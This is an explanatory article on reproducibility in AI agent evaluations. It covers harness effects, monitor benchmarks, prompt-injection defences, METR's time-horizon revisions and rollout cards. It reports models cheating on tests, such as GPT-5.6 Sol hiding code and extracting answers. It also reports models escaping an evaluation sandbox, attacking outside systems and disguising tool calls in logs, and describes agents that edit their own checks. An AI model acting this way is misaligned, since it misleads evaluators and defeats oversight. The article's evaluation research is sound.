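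A tiny rounding difference usually doesn't change the output, because one token is well ahead of the rest. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer then continues from that token, so the two answers can drift further apart. In a chat, this may only change the phrasing, but in an agent test it may lead to a different tool call.

A fixed seed doesn't stop scores from varying between runs at temperature 0, because it controls only the random draws and there are none at that setting. A team that runs an open model itself can use software whose calculations don't depend on how requests are batched, though it is usually slower. A customer of a commercial service normally can't do this and has to repeat the test to find out how much the score varies.

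### Repeated runs in PASTABench

PASTABench tests language models as safety monitors. The monitor reads the record of an agent's work one turn at a time and decides after each turn whether to interrupt the agent. The benchmark has 1,139 stored trajectories, each marked at the turn where the first sign of danger appears and the turn where the harm would become irreversible. An interruption counts as perfect if it falls between these points and the monitor names the right type of risk. Among 16 models, GPT-4o had the highest rate of perfect interruptions at 40.74%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 39.42%.

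Sun and colleagues ran each model once at temperature 0 for these results. To see how much chance could affect the scores, they also ran seven models eight times each at temperature 0.7. The largest standard deviation was 1.22 points. This is good evidence that the benchmark's large score differences are not due to chance in a single run. The 1.32-point gap between first and second place is much less certain because it is about as large as that standard deviation.

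The low variation is due in large part to the test's design. The trajectories are already written, so a monitor's decision cannot change what the agent does next. If the monitor lets a turn pass in one run but interrupts there in another, the runs differ on that trajectory, but the other 1,138 trajectories do not change. Within each trajectory, every monitor reads the same turns until it interrupts.

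An agent's actions determine part of the test it faces. If it opens one email instead of another, it gets different information, which affects its next action and may change the files it works on. If two runs of the same task have a 2% chance of diverging at each step, the chance that they have diverged after 30 steps is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Many of the diverging runs will still end the same way, so the score will vary less than the paths do, but the monitor's results don't show how much less.

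The standard deviation also depends on the number of cases, because random differences between individual cases partly cancel out over 1,139 trajectories. With a tenth as many, it would be about three times as large, even if each case were no less predictable. Mistral Large 2's standard deviation in *AgentHarm* was about seven times the largest in PASTABench. The two figures come from different scores and temperatures, so they don't isolate the effect of acting, but they show why a test of monitors can't supply the error margin for an agent benchmark.

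An agent benchmark therefore needs its own repeated runs, and each must start from a fresh copy of the environment. Otherwise, a file the agent deleted in the first run will still be missing in the second, and the variation between runs will reflect leftover changes as well as chance.

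## The same model under different harnesses

Repeated runs measure how much a score varies under one harness, but not how much it would change under another. One of the largest recorded gaps between harnesses comes from a test of capability, not safety. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day in September 2026.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

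ARC Prize is a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. The benchmark measures whether the agent finishes and how few actions it needs.

A game takes many requests to the model, and the two harnesses differ in what carries over from one request to the next. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write. Under the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's interface also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). The model can reuse earlier work that it would otherwise have to write down or repeat.

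The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness is over 80 points at low effort and still 35.9 points at maximum effort. The choice of harness therefore also affects conclusions about reasoning effort. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the Standard harness but less than one point under the Provider Adapter, where every score was already near the ceiling. The higher-scoring Provider Adapter also cost less to run at maximum effort, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

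OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many reports compared that figure with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Under the Standard harness, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is a very large improvement over 7.8% but not a near-perfect result.

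### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Few benchmarks have results that allow such a comparison. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine agent benchmarks and looked for earlier tests of the models they planned to run. They found only two benchmarks on which four or more of these models had been tested with the same harness.

Kapoor and colleagues then built a common system for running agents, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on the nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. These are also capability benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The researchers conclude that the harness strongly affects accuracy and cost, but most of the benchmarks have only one harness. They could compare harnesses on only the three benchmarks with two usable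 ones: CORE-Bench Hard (which asks agents to reproduce published research), a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and Online Mind2Web.

A fourth comparison, on the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench Airline, failed because of the harness. One harness gave the model worked examples, and an automated check of the logs found that test data had leaked to the agent. The team had already paid for the runs but discarded those results.

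*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several results from other studies in which the same model scored differently under different harnesses. On CORE-Bench's hard tasks, GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a harness written for the benchmark and 6.7% with AutoGPT, a general-purpose one. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in Cursor, a commercial code editor, and 2% in the open-source OpenCode. That sixfold difference is uncertain because the test had only 50 tasks, of which the model solved six in Cursor and one in OpenCode.

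The leaderboard's most surprising result is that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. The comparison covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 tokens, the default in LiteLLM, a library that translates requests between providers. OpenAI doesn't disclose its budget, so "high" may mean a quite different amount of reasoning for o4-mini. The finding describes 2025 models under particular harnesses and shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher at maximum effort than with no reasoning.

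### Safety scores for six models in four configurations

Many readers first saw the largest comparison of safety scores in a LessWrong post, Gringras's *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), which reported 62,808 observations. The October 2026 version of the accompanying paper, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), keeps 60,112 of them and corrects several figures.

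Six models answered up to 2,617 questions in each of four configurations. The questions came from established tests of social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sensible refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. In the direct configuration, the model received only the question. In the ReAct configuration, it could reason, call three simple tools and read the results before answering. A third configuration added a critic, a second instance of the same model that reviewed the draft answer. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call and combined the answers.

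The average share of safe answers was 75.9% in the direct configuration, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to count two configurations as equivalent if they differed by no more than two percentage points. ReAct and the critic were within that margin of the direct configuration. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

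These averages hide opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Much of the loss on the other tests seems to come from how map-reduce passes on the questions, most of which were multiple-choice. When the model split a question into parts, the parts almost always left out the answer options, which reappeared only in the final call. Gringras checked 150 such cases, half of which had options at the start. Option markers appeared in 0 of 150 calls in the first round of partial questions, 3 of 148 in the second and 5 of 125 in the third.

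Gringras then restored the options to every call and repeated 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. DeepSeek V3.2 gave 162, 101 and 141 under the same three conditions. Llama 4 Maverick recovered none of its loss. For most of the models, much of the apparent loss of safety came from the harness withholding options they needed to answer the question, though someone who deploys that harness would still get the worse answers.

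Changing only the prompts inside a harness can change a model's score. In a further experiment, six models each answered 300 BBQ questions through a chain of four calls, and only the wording of the instructions varied. With neutral wording, accuracy stayed within four points of the baseline. With instructions to search aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models more often answered that a question could not be decided even though the passage contained the answer. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six.

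The forum post was not peer-reviewed, and its later corrections are substantial. It reported a 16.2-point difference between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same BBQ questions, which the paper now gives as 4.8 points. It attributed 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. It also claimed that the effect of the harness "was actually a format finding", based partly on an experiment in which every call received the whole question. That experiment could not test what happens when a harness splits questions up, and the paper no longer makes the claim. The paper still reports the 7.3-point loss and the opposite shifts in sycophancy.

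Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points without that model. A more serious weakness is that the tests evaluate answers and give an agent almost nothing to act on. Even in the ReAct configuration, the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with recorded steps.

### When the agent can do damage

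HarnessAudit, a benchmark by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), examines what agents do on the way to an answer. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. A team of agents shares the work under rules about which tools and records each agent may use and what information they may exchange. The harness logs every action, and the auditors compare the log with the rules after the run. The safety score starts at 1 and falls as violations become more frequent or more serious.

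The study covers ten combinations of model and harness, but only three harnesses. Seven models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Three of them also ran in their makers' own products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex:

| Model | Safety in OpenClaw | Safety in maker's harness | Task completion in OpenClaw | Task completion in maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
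| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

All three models completed more of their tasks in their makers' harnesses. Both Claude models also became safer there, while GPT-5.4 became less safe and dropped from first place to last. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's decline to the many more actions it took in Codex, since violations rose with the number of actions across the study.

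Three pairs without error margins are weak evidence for a ranking. They also don't support the conclusion that harness design "sets the ceiling" for safe deployment, because safety scores within OpenClaw ranged from 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a wider spread than any change of harness produced. The paper is also inconsistent about the best overall score, which is 0.32 in the text but 0.41, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the table.

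A harness designed as a defence can have a much larger effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, used a language model to rewrite a harness repeatedly, keeping versions that resisted prompt injection without losing too much useful work. On AgentDyn, a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 282 of 560 cases (50.4%) under the initial harness and 17 of 560 (3.0%) under the chosen one. The agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks during attacks under the chosen harness. Because the search used results from the same benchmark, the 3.0% may not hold for new kinds of attack.

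The same experiments show that a defensive harness can reduce successful attacks on one model and increase them on another. With Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's privileges, successful attacks fell from 282 to 66 on GPT-4o-mini but rose from 180 to 510 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. Wang and colleagues set up Progent themselves to compare it with their own method, so their set-up may partly explain the result. CaMeL, another defence, stopped every attack on both models, but neither model completed any user tasks during the attacks.

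OpenAI has reported an even larger difference, according to Gertler and colleagues. In July 2026, its models escaped the isolation of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised outside systems. OpenAI then developed a test of how readily models attack systems outside their assignment. In preliminary experiments, switching from the research set-up to a production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI measured this itself on a single evaluation, so the factor should not be applied to other risks. Still, the difference means that a result such as "the model attacked outside systems in x% of runs" is hard to interpret without knowing the harness.

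### What a harness record contains

A product name such as "Claude Code" covers many versions and configurations. A second team needs enough detail to rebuild the one that produced the score:

| Item | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The repository and the exact commit, an identifier for one saved state of the code | Kapoor and colleagues had to modify existing harnesses to prevent failures, so the harness's name no longer identified the code |
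| Prompts | The full system prompt and the prompts for internal steps, such as a critic | Rewording a review step cost Mistral Large 2 22 points on BBQ |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, parameters and permissions | A tool can change after a tester has approved it |
| Limits | Maximum steps, model calls, tokens and time | A configuration error gave Gringras's multi-step harnesses half the planned token limit |
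| Retries | Which errors trigger a retry, and how many are allowed | A retry gives the agent another chance to finish, or to do harm |
| Context management | What the harness keeps, shortens or deletes between requests | This separated the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses |
| Environment | A digest of each container image | The content behind a tag can change |
| Dependencies | Exact versions of all libraries | LiteLLM initially didn't support GPT-5's reasoning |

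The list of dependencies matters even if nobody edits the harness, because a fresh installation may fetch a newer library, which can change how the same commit behaves. Research groups also sometimes replace their infrastructure. METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete, did so for its time-horizon tests.

Gertler and colleagues propose a standard format for such records that divides the harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. They list sandboxing and permissions separately because either can fail without the other. An agent may stay inside its sandbox, the technical boundary around its work, and still delete files there without authorisation. A single "security" entry would not show which safeguard had failed.

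The proposed format's main addition to earlier ones is a record of changes during a run. Some agents can edit their own instructions, tools and settings. An agent might change a test so that it accepts unfinished work, give a new tool permission to write files, and then switch off the approval step for that tool. The harness at the end would differ from the one named in the report. The record therefore covers what the developer released, which parts may change, the starting configuration, every important change, and the final configuration and outcome.

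The agent must not be able to write to this record. Even then, it can be hard to log commands accurately. In the July 2026 incident, investigators found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one executed. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such calls. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the recorder to compare its entries with independent observations of the system.

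The proposal is still untested as a standard, and its evidence comes mostly from coding agents. The example entry, compiled from public documentation, shows that Claude Code does not produce the three records for individual runs by itself. The format also treats the environment as separate from the harness and has no required field for library versions, so a benchmark would need to add both. Vendors may object to publishing their prompts and code, but Gertler and colleagues suggest that they could publish digests instead and show the files to authorised auditors.

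*Evolution Under Fire* follows much of this practice because its search would not work without it. Each version of the harness is a complete directory, including its prompts and helper programs. For each version, the archive stores the parent version, the exact edits, a digest of the resulting directory and the test results. Rejected versions stay in the archive. During a test, the directory is read-only, and the agent has at most 16 steps and 16 model calls. Retries and calls to a planner or critic count towards the same limit, so a version can't improve its score by using more computation.

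### Shared and tuned harnesses

A complete record identifies the harness, but testers still have to decide which one to use. They can run every model in a shared harness or run each in a harness tuned to it, often by the model's developer.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different providers under the same minimal conditions, so a provider can't raise its model's score by building a custom harness. ARC Prize considers this restriction fair because the Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the games, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence should need nothing more.

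OpenAI made the opposite case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one of the games, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's harness preserved its reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its technical point that the Standard harness had left much of the model's ability unused.

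A shared harness can also favour models trained under similar conditions. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train some models with particular harnesses, and a model may do worse when the tools or message format are unfamiliar. Using a harness tuned for each model avoids this problem, but the results then also depend on the developer's engineering. If GPT-5.4 in Codex commits more violations than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the result compares two products and cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models.

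The appropriate harness depends on the claim. A shared harness supports a statement such as "under this version of OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 committed fewer violations than Claude Sonnet 4.6". It doesn't support the same ranking for other harnesses, and HarnessAudit found the reverse when each model ran in its maker's harness. A test in the maker's harness supports a claim about the product customers use, if the version, settings and safeguards match. It provides little evidence of how the model would behave if a customer connected it to different software.

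A tuned harness matters most for claims about what a model cannot do. An agent that fails to carry out an attack under a minimal harness may have lacked only the memory or tools to finish. The tester should then try to build a harness in which the attack succeeds, and report how much effort went into the attempt. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out in that set-up, but if every attempt fails, the tester can claim only that the team did not find a way with the harnesses it tried.

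Running each model in both a shared and a tuned harness would separate some of these influences, but the cost varies greatly between benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost less than $2 each on average, while a single Astra result on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Despite the cost, ARC Prize plans to report scores from both of its harnesses from now on and to label each score with its test conditions.

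## How METR revised its time-horizon figures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, changed the tasks, test software and statistics behind its best-known figures, agents' time horizons, after developers and forecasters had begun citing them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

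Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The time horizon measures capability, but developers and forecasters cite it as evidence about risk because an agent would have to complete a long series of steps to cause some of the most serious harms. These include automating AI research and rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement in both respects, partly because its horizon was only 2 hours 42 minutes.

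### From test runs to a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

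A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours can reliably solve some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks and new software in January 2026

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or made it easy for an agent to earn credit without doing the work. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect.

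To separate the effects of the two changes, METR also ran the old tasks in Inspect with five models. One was Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon in version 1.0:

| Measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks | Software | Horizon in minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 170 | Vivaria | 289 (110 to 1,268) |
| Comparison run | 170 | Inspect | 270 (106 to 1,258) |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | Inspect | 320 (170 to 729) |

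The new software lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50, so 4 hours 49 minutes became 5 hours 20 minutes. Both shifts are small compared with the intervals. Some other models were more sensitive to the software. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's estimate from 94 minutes to 78. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria.

Version 1.1 mainly made the time-horizon estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times, because the suite now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

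The revision also made progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Changes like these shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, in part because providers had withdrawn some of the others, so the two trends come from different sets of models. METR also thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

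### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and it explained the mistake in a post on 20 March (METR, 2026). The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, and the penalty was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow.

If a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 4 hours when β is 1 and about 5.7 hours when β is 0.8, because a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The actual fit adjusts h and β together, but for strong models the error still lengthened the horizon. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

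METR charted the corrected horizon of Opus 4.5 but did not give the number in the text. A cut of up to 20% would put it between 256 and 320 minutes, which includes the 289 minutes of version 1.0. The correction five weeks later may therefore have erased most or all of the January increase.

METR handled the January revision well. It published the old and new figures side by side, separated the effect of the software from that of the tasks, and explained why it left some models out. Its web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers both versions. The page lists the March correction among its updates, but the corrected figures kept the label "Time Horizon 1.1", so a "version 1.1 horizon" for Opus 4.5 can mean either January's 320 minutes or March's lower figure.

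METR's own material also still contains older figures. In August 2026, the page's answers to common questions still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes), which fits version 1.0 and is far below the 214 minutes of version 1.1. The evaluation report for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes), but the January announcement lists 173 minutes as the version 1.0 figure and doesn't explain the difference.

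A corrected figure should get a new version number, and the old figure should stay visible. If METR had called the March figures 1.1.1, a reader who found "320 minutes" in an article could tell that it predated the fix. Keeping the old figure lets the reader confirm that the article quoted METR correctly at the time. Both practices take very little work, and they also apply to a safety benchmark whose grader or reporting rule turns out to contain an error.

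### How much the remaining choices matter

The March post also tested other defensible ways to analyse the same data, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. That model's corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes is close to the length of METR's longest tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

One test changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower and raise the 50% horizon, as the penalty did.

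Errors in the task lengths could matter even more. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but the method extrapolates beyond the data, and METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. Most of the alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons but stayed inside the published confidence intervals. The choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

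### When the agent cheats

The reporting rule had a far larger effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

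| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR published all three results and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

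METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so the conclusion didn't depend much on the time-horizon estimate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says this arrangement changed none of its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

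An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed successes that came from exploiting the scoring. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. Reporting the effect on the result would be especially useful, because the review more than halved the GPT-5.4 estimate.

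METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. If this process misses a run in which the model cheated, the run counts as a success, so the published horizon also depends on how well METR detects cheating. Prompt wording matters too, because METR believes it can influence how often a model cheats.

### Sixteen hours as a claim ceiling

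On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and gave the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours. It also included a notice that sets an explicit claim ceiling: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The suite has few long tasks, and none takes a human more than 30 hours, so few results constrain the curve beyond 16 hours. Soon after releasing version 1.1, METR (2026) reported that the expanded suite was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

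METR also describes the limits of its time-horizon figures. The human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project, such as new hires, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work. In a January 2026 note, one of the original paper's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026).

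The press mostly relayed METR's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and reported that METR trusted none of the values. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) mentioned the dependence on scoring in its headline and explained that a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quoted METR's disclaimer in full, but also used the 11.3-hour figure to rank the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, which requires the robust measurement METR said it didn't have.

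Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, stated that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that version 1.1 gives for the period since 2023, so the summary appears to have attributed the newer figure to the original version.

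Forecasters use the horizon to make predictions well beyond the measured range. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He draws on internal data from OpenAI and Google, with little from Anthropic, and credits METR with recognising the gap between its tasks and real work.

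Forecasters can also revise their predictions in response to results that METR later corrects. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who now works at METR revisited her January 2026 predictions a month later and found those for software engineering much too conservative. METR's March correction then lowered the newest models' horizons. This doesn't necessarily undermine her conclusion, but anyone checking her reasoning needs the figures as they stood in February.

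METR has since begun to raise the limit with an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people score them instead of an automatic check, so METR also has to explain how the graders decided. METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

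### What outsiders can recompute

METR publishes its analysis code and data for versions 1.0 and 1.1, so outsiders can refit the curves, change the weights, leave out tasks and recalculate the doubling times.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The resulting horizons better predicted results left out of the fit. Tasks that take a human 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress.

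Outsiders can't rerun most of the test, because only 34 of the 228 tasks are public. METR keeps the rest confidential so developers can't train on them, and uses them to check results on the public tasks. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the optimisation problems among them.

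Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the decisions about cheating. They would need the trajectories, which contain the tasks' instructions and so can't be published without revealing the tasks. A score file could mark every disqualified attempt and the type of cheating without revealing the tasks. Anyone could then recompute a horizon under all three rules that METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they still couldn't check whether the reviewers were right.

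## Keeping the raw runs and scoring them again

Outsiders could check decisions like METR's if researchers published the trajectories behind every agent score, together with the rule that produced the score. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose publishing both and call the package a rollout card. They support the proposal with an audit of evaluation software and two experiments using runs that other teams had already published.

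### Failed runs in 50 code repositories

Some agent runs end for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, such as a container crash, a timed-out request to the model, or a reply from the grading model that the software can't read. The software then has to count the run as a failure, leave it out or try again. In April 2026, Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 public repositories, each at a fixed commit, to see how each handles such runs. The sample includes SWE-bench, WebArena, AgentBench, Inspect and several programs for training models. None of the 50 repositories reports failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

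The auditors graded each repository from 0 (all failures visible) to 3 (a failure can change the number a paper would cite). Eleven entries received a 3. Another 31 received a 2, because readers can't tell from the published output what happened to the failed runs. Nine received a 1 for logging failures somewhere without counting them in the results, and none received a 0. The entries add up to 51 because one repository has two entries, for two tests that handle failures differently.

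FastChat, the software behind the MT-Bench scores for chat models, asks a language model to rate each answer and searches the reply for a number. If it finds none, it stores a rating of −1. It later removes every −1 before computing the average, so readers can't tell from the average how many answers were excluded. Programs can also treat the same timeout differently. When a container times out during a SWE-bench test, the official harness counts the task as unsolved, while SWE-agent can drop it from the submission, which reduces the denominator by one.

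In a safety test, a crashed run can hide harm. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 20 of 500 runs and 50 of the other runs crash. The harm rate is 4.0% if the team counts the crashed runs as harmless, 4.4% if it leaves them out, and 14% if it counts them all as harmful. Readers can work out this range only if they know how many runs crashed.

Masters and colleagues picked the repositories deliberately, so their result is not an estimate for the whole field. They link each judgement to the exact lines of code, so readers can easily dispute it. The audit covers what software reports, which may differ from what a paper reports. For example, AgentBench's code computes accuracy only over runs without an error, but its paper includes the table of how runs ended. Inspect came closest to a clean result. It shows errors for individual tasks by default, but a common alternative setting omits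 them without reporting how many there were.

### Thirty-seven discrepancies

The auditors also listed 37 cases in which two programs or reports give different values for what looks like the same quantity. Twenty-two concern task success, nine concern cost or token counts, and six concern timing. For example, two ways of counting cached text gave 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for one request. SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt at a task, while the related mini-swe-agent counts only the last. SWE-agent's figure can therefore be 30% to 100% higher when a task needs retries.

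The paper classifies only five of its 37 cases as holding the same output, request or submission fixed, although its abstract describes all 37 as differences "for fixed evidence". Four of the five concern tokens or cost. The fifth compares the SWE-bench results of SWE-agent and Agentless, but each harness produced its own patches, so the outputs differed. The largest gap in task success, up to 24.6 points, comes from different prompt templates, so the model received different input. The catalogue is good evidence that figures with the same name often aren't comparable, but much weaker evidence of how far a reporting rule alone can move a score, which the second experiment tests directly.

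### What a rollout card contains

The core of a rollout card is the run record, a folder with a manifest and five files to which the harness only ever adds lines:

- **Events:** messages, tool calls and their results, with times
- **Nodes:** the tasks, their status and the agent assigned to each
- **Edges:** which tasks depend on which
- **Mutations:** every change of state, with the old value, the new value, who made the change and why
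- **Annotations:** labels that people or programs add to the record

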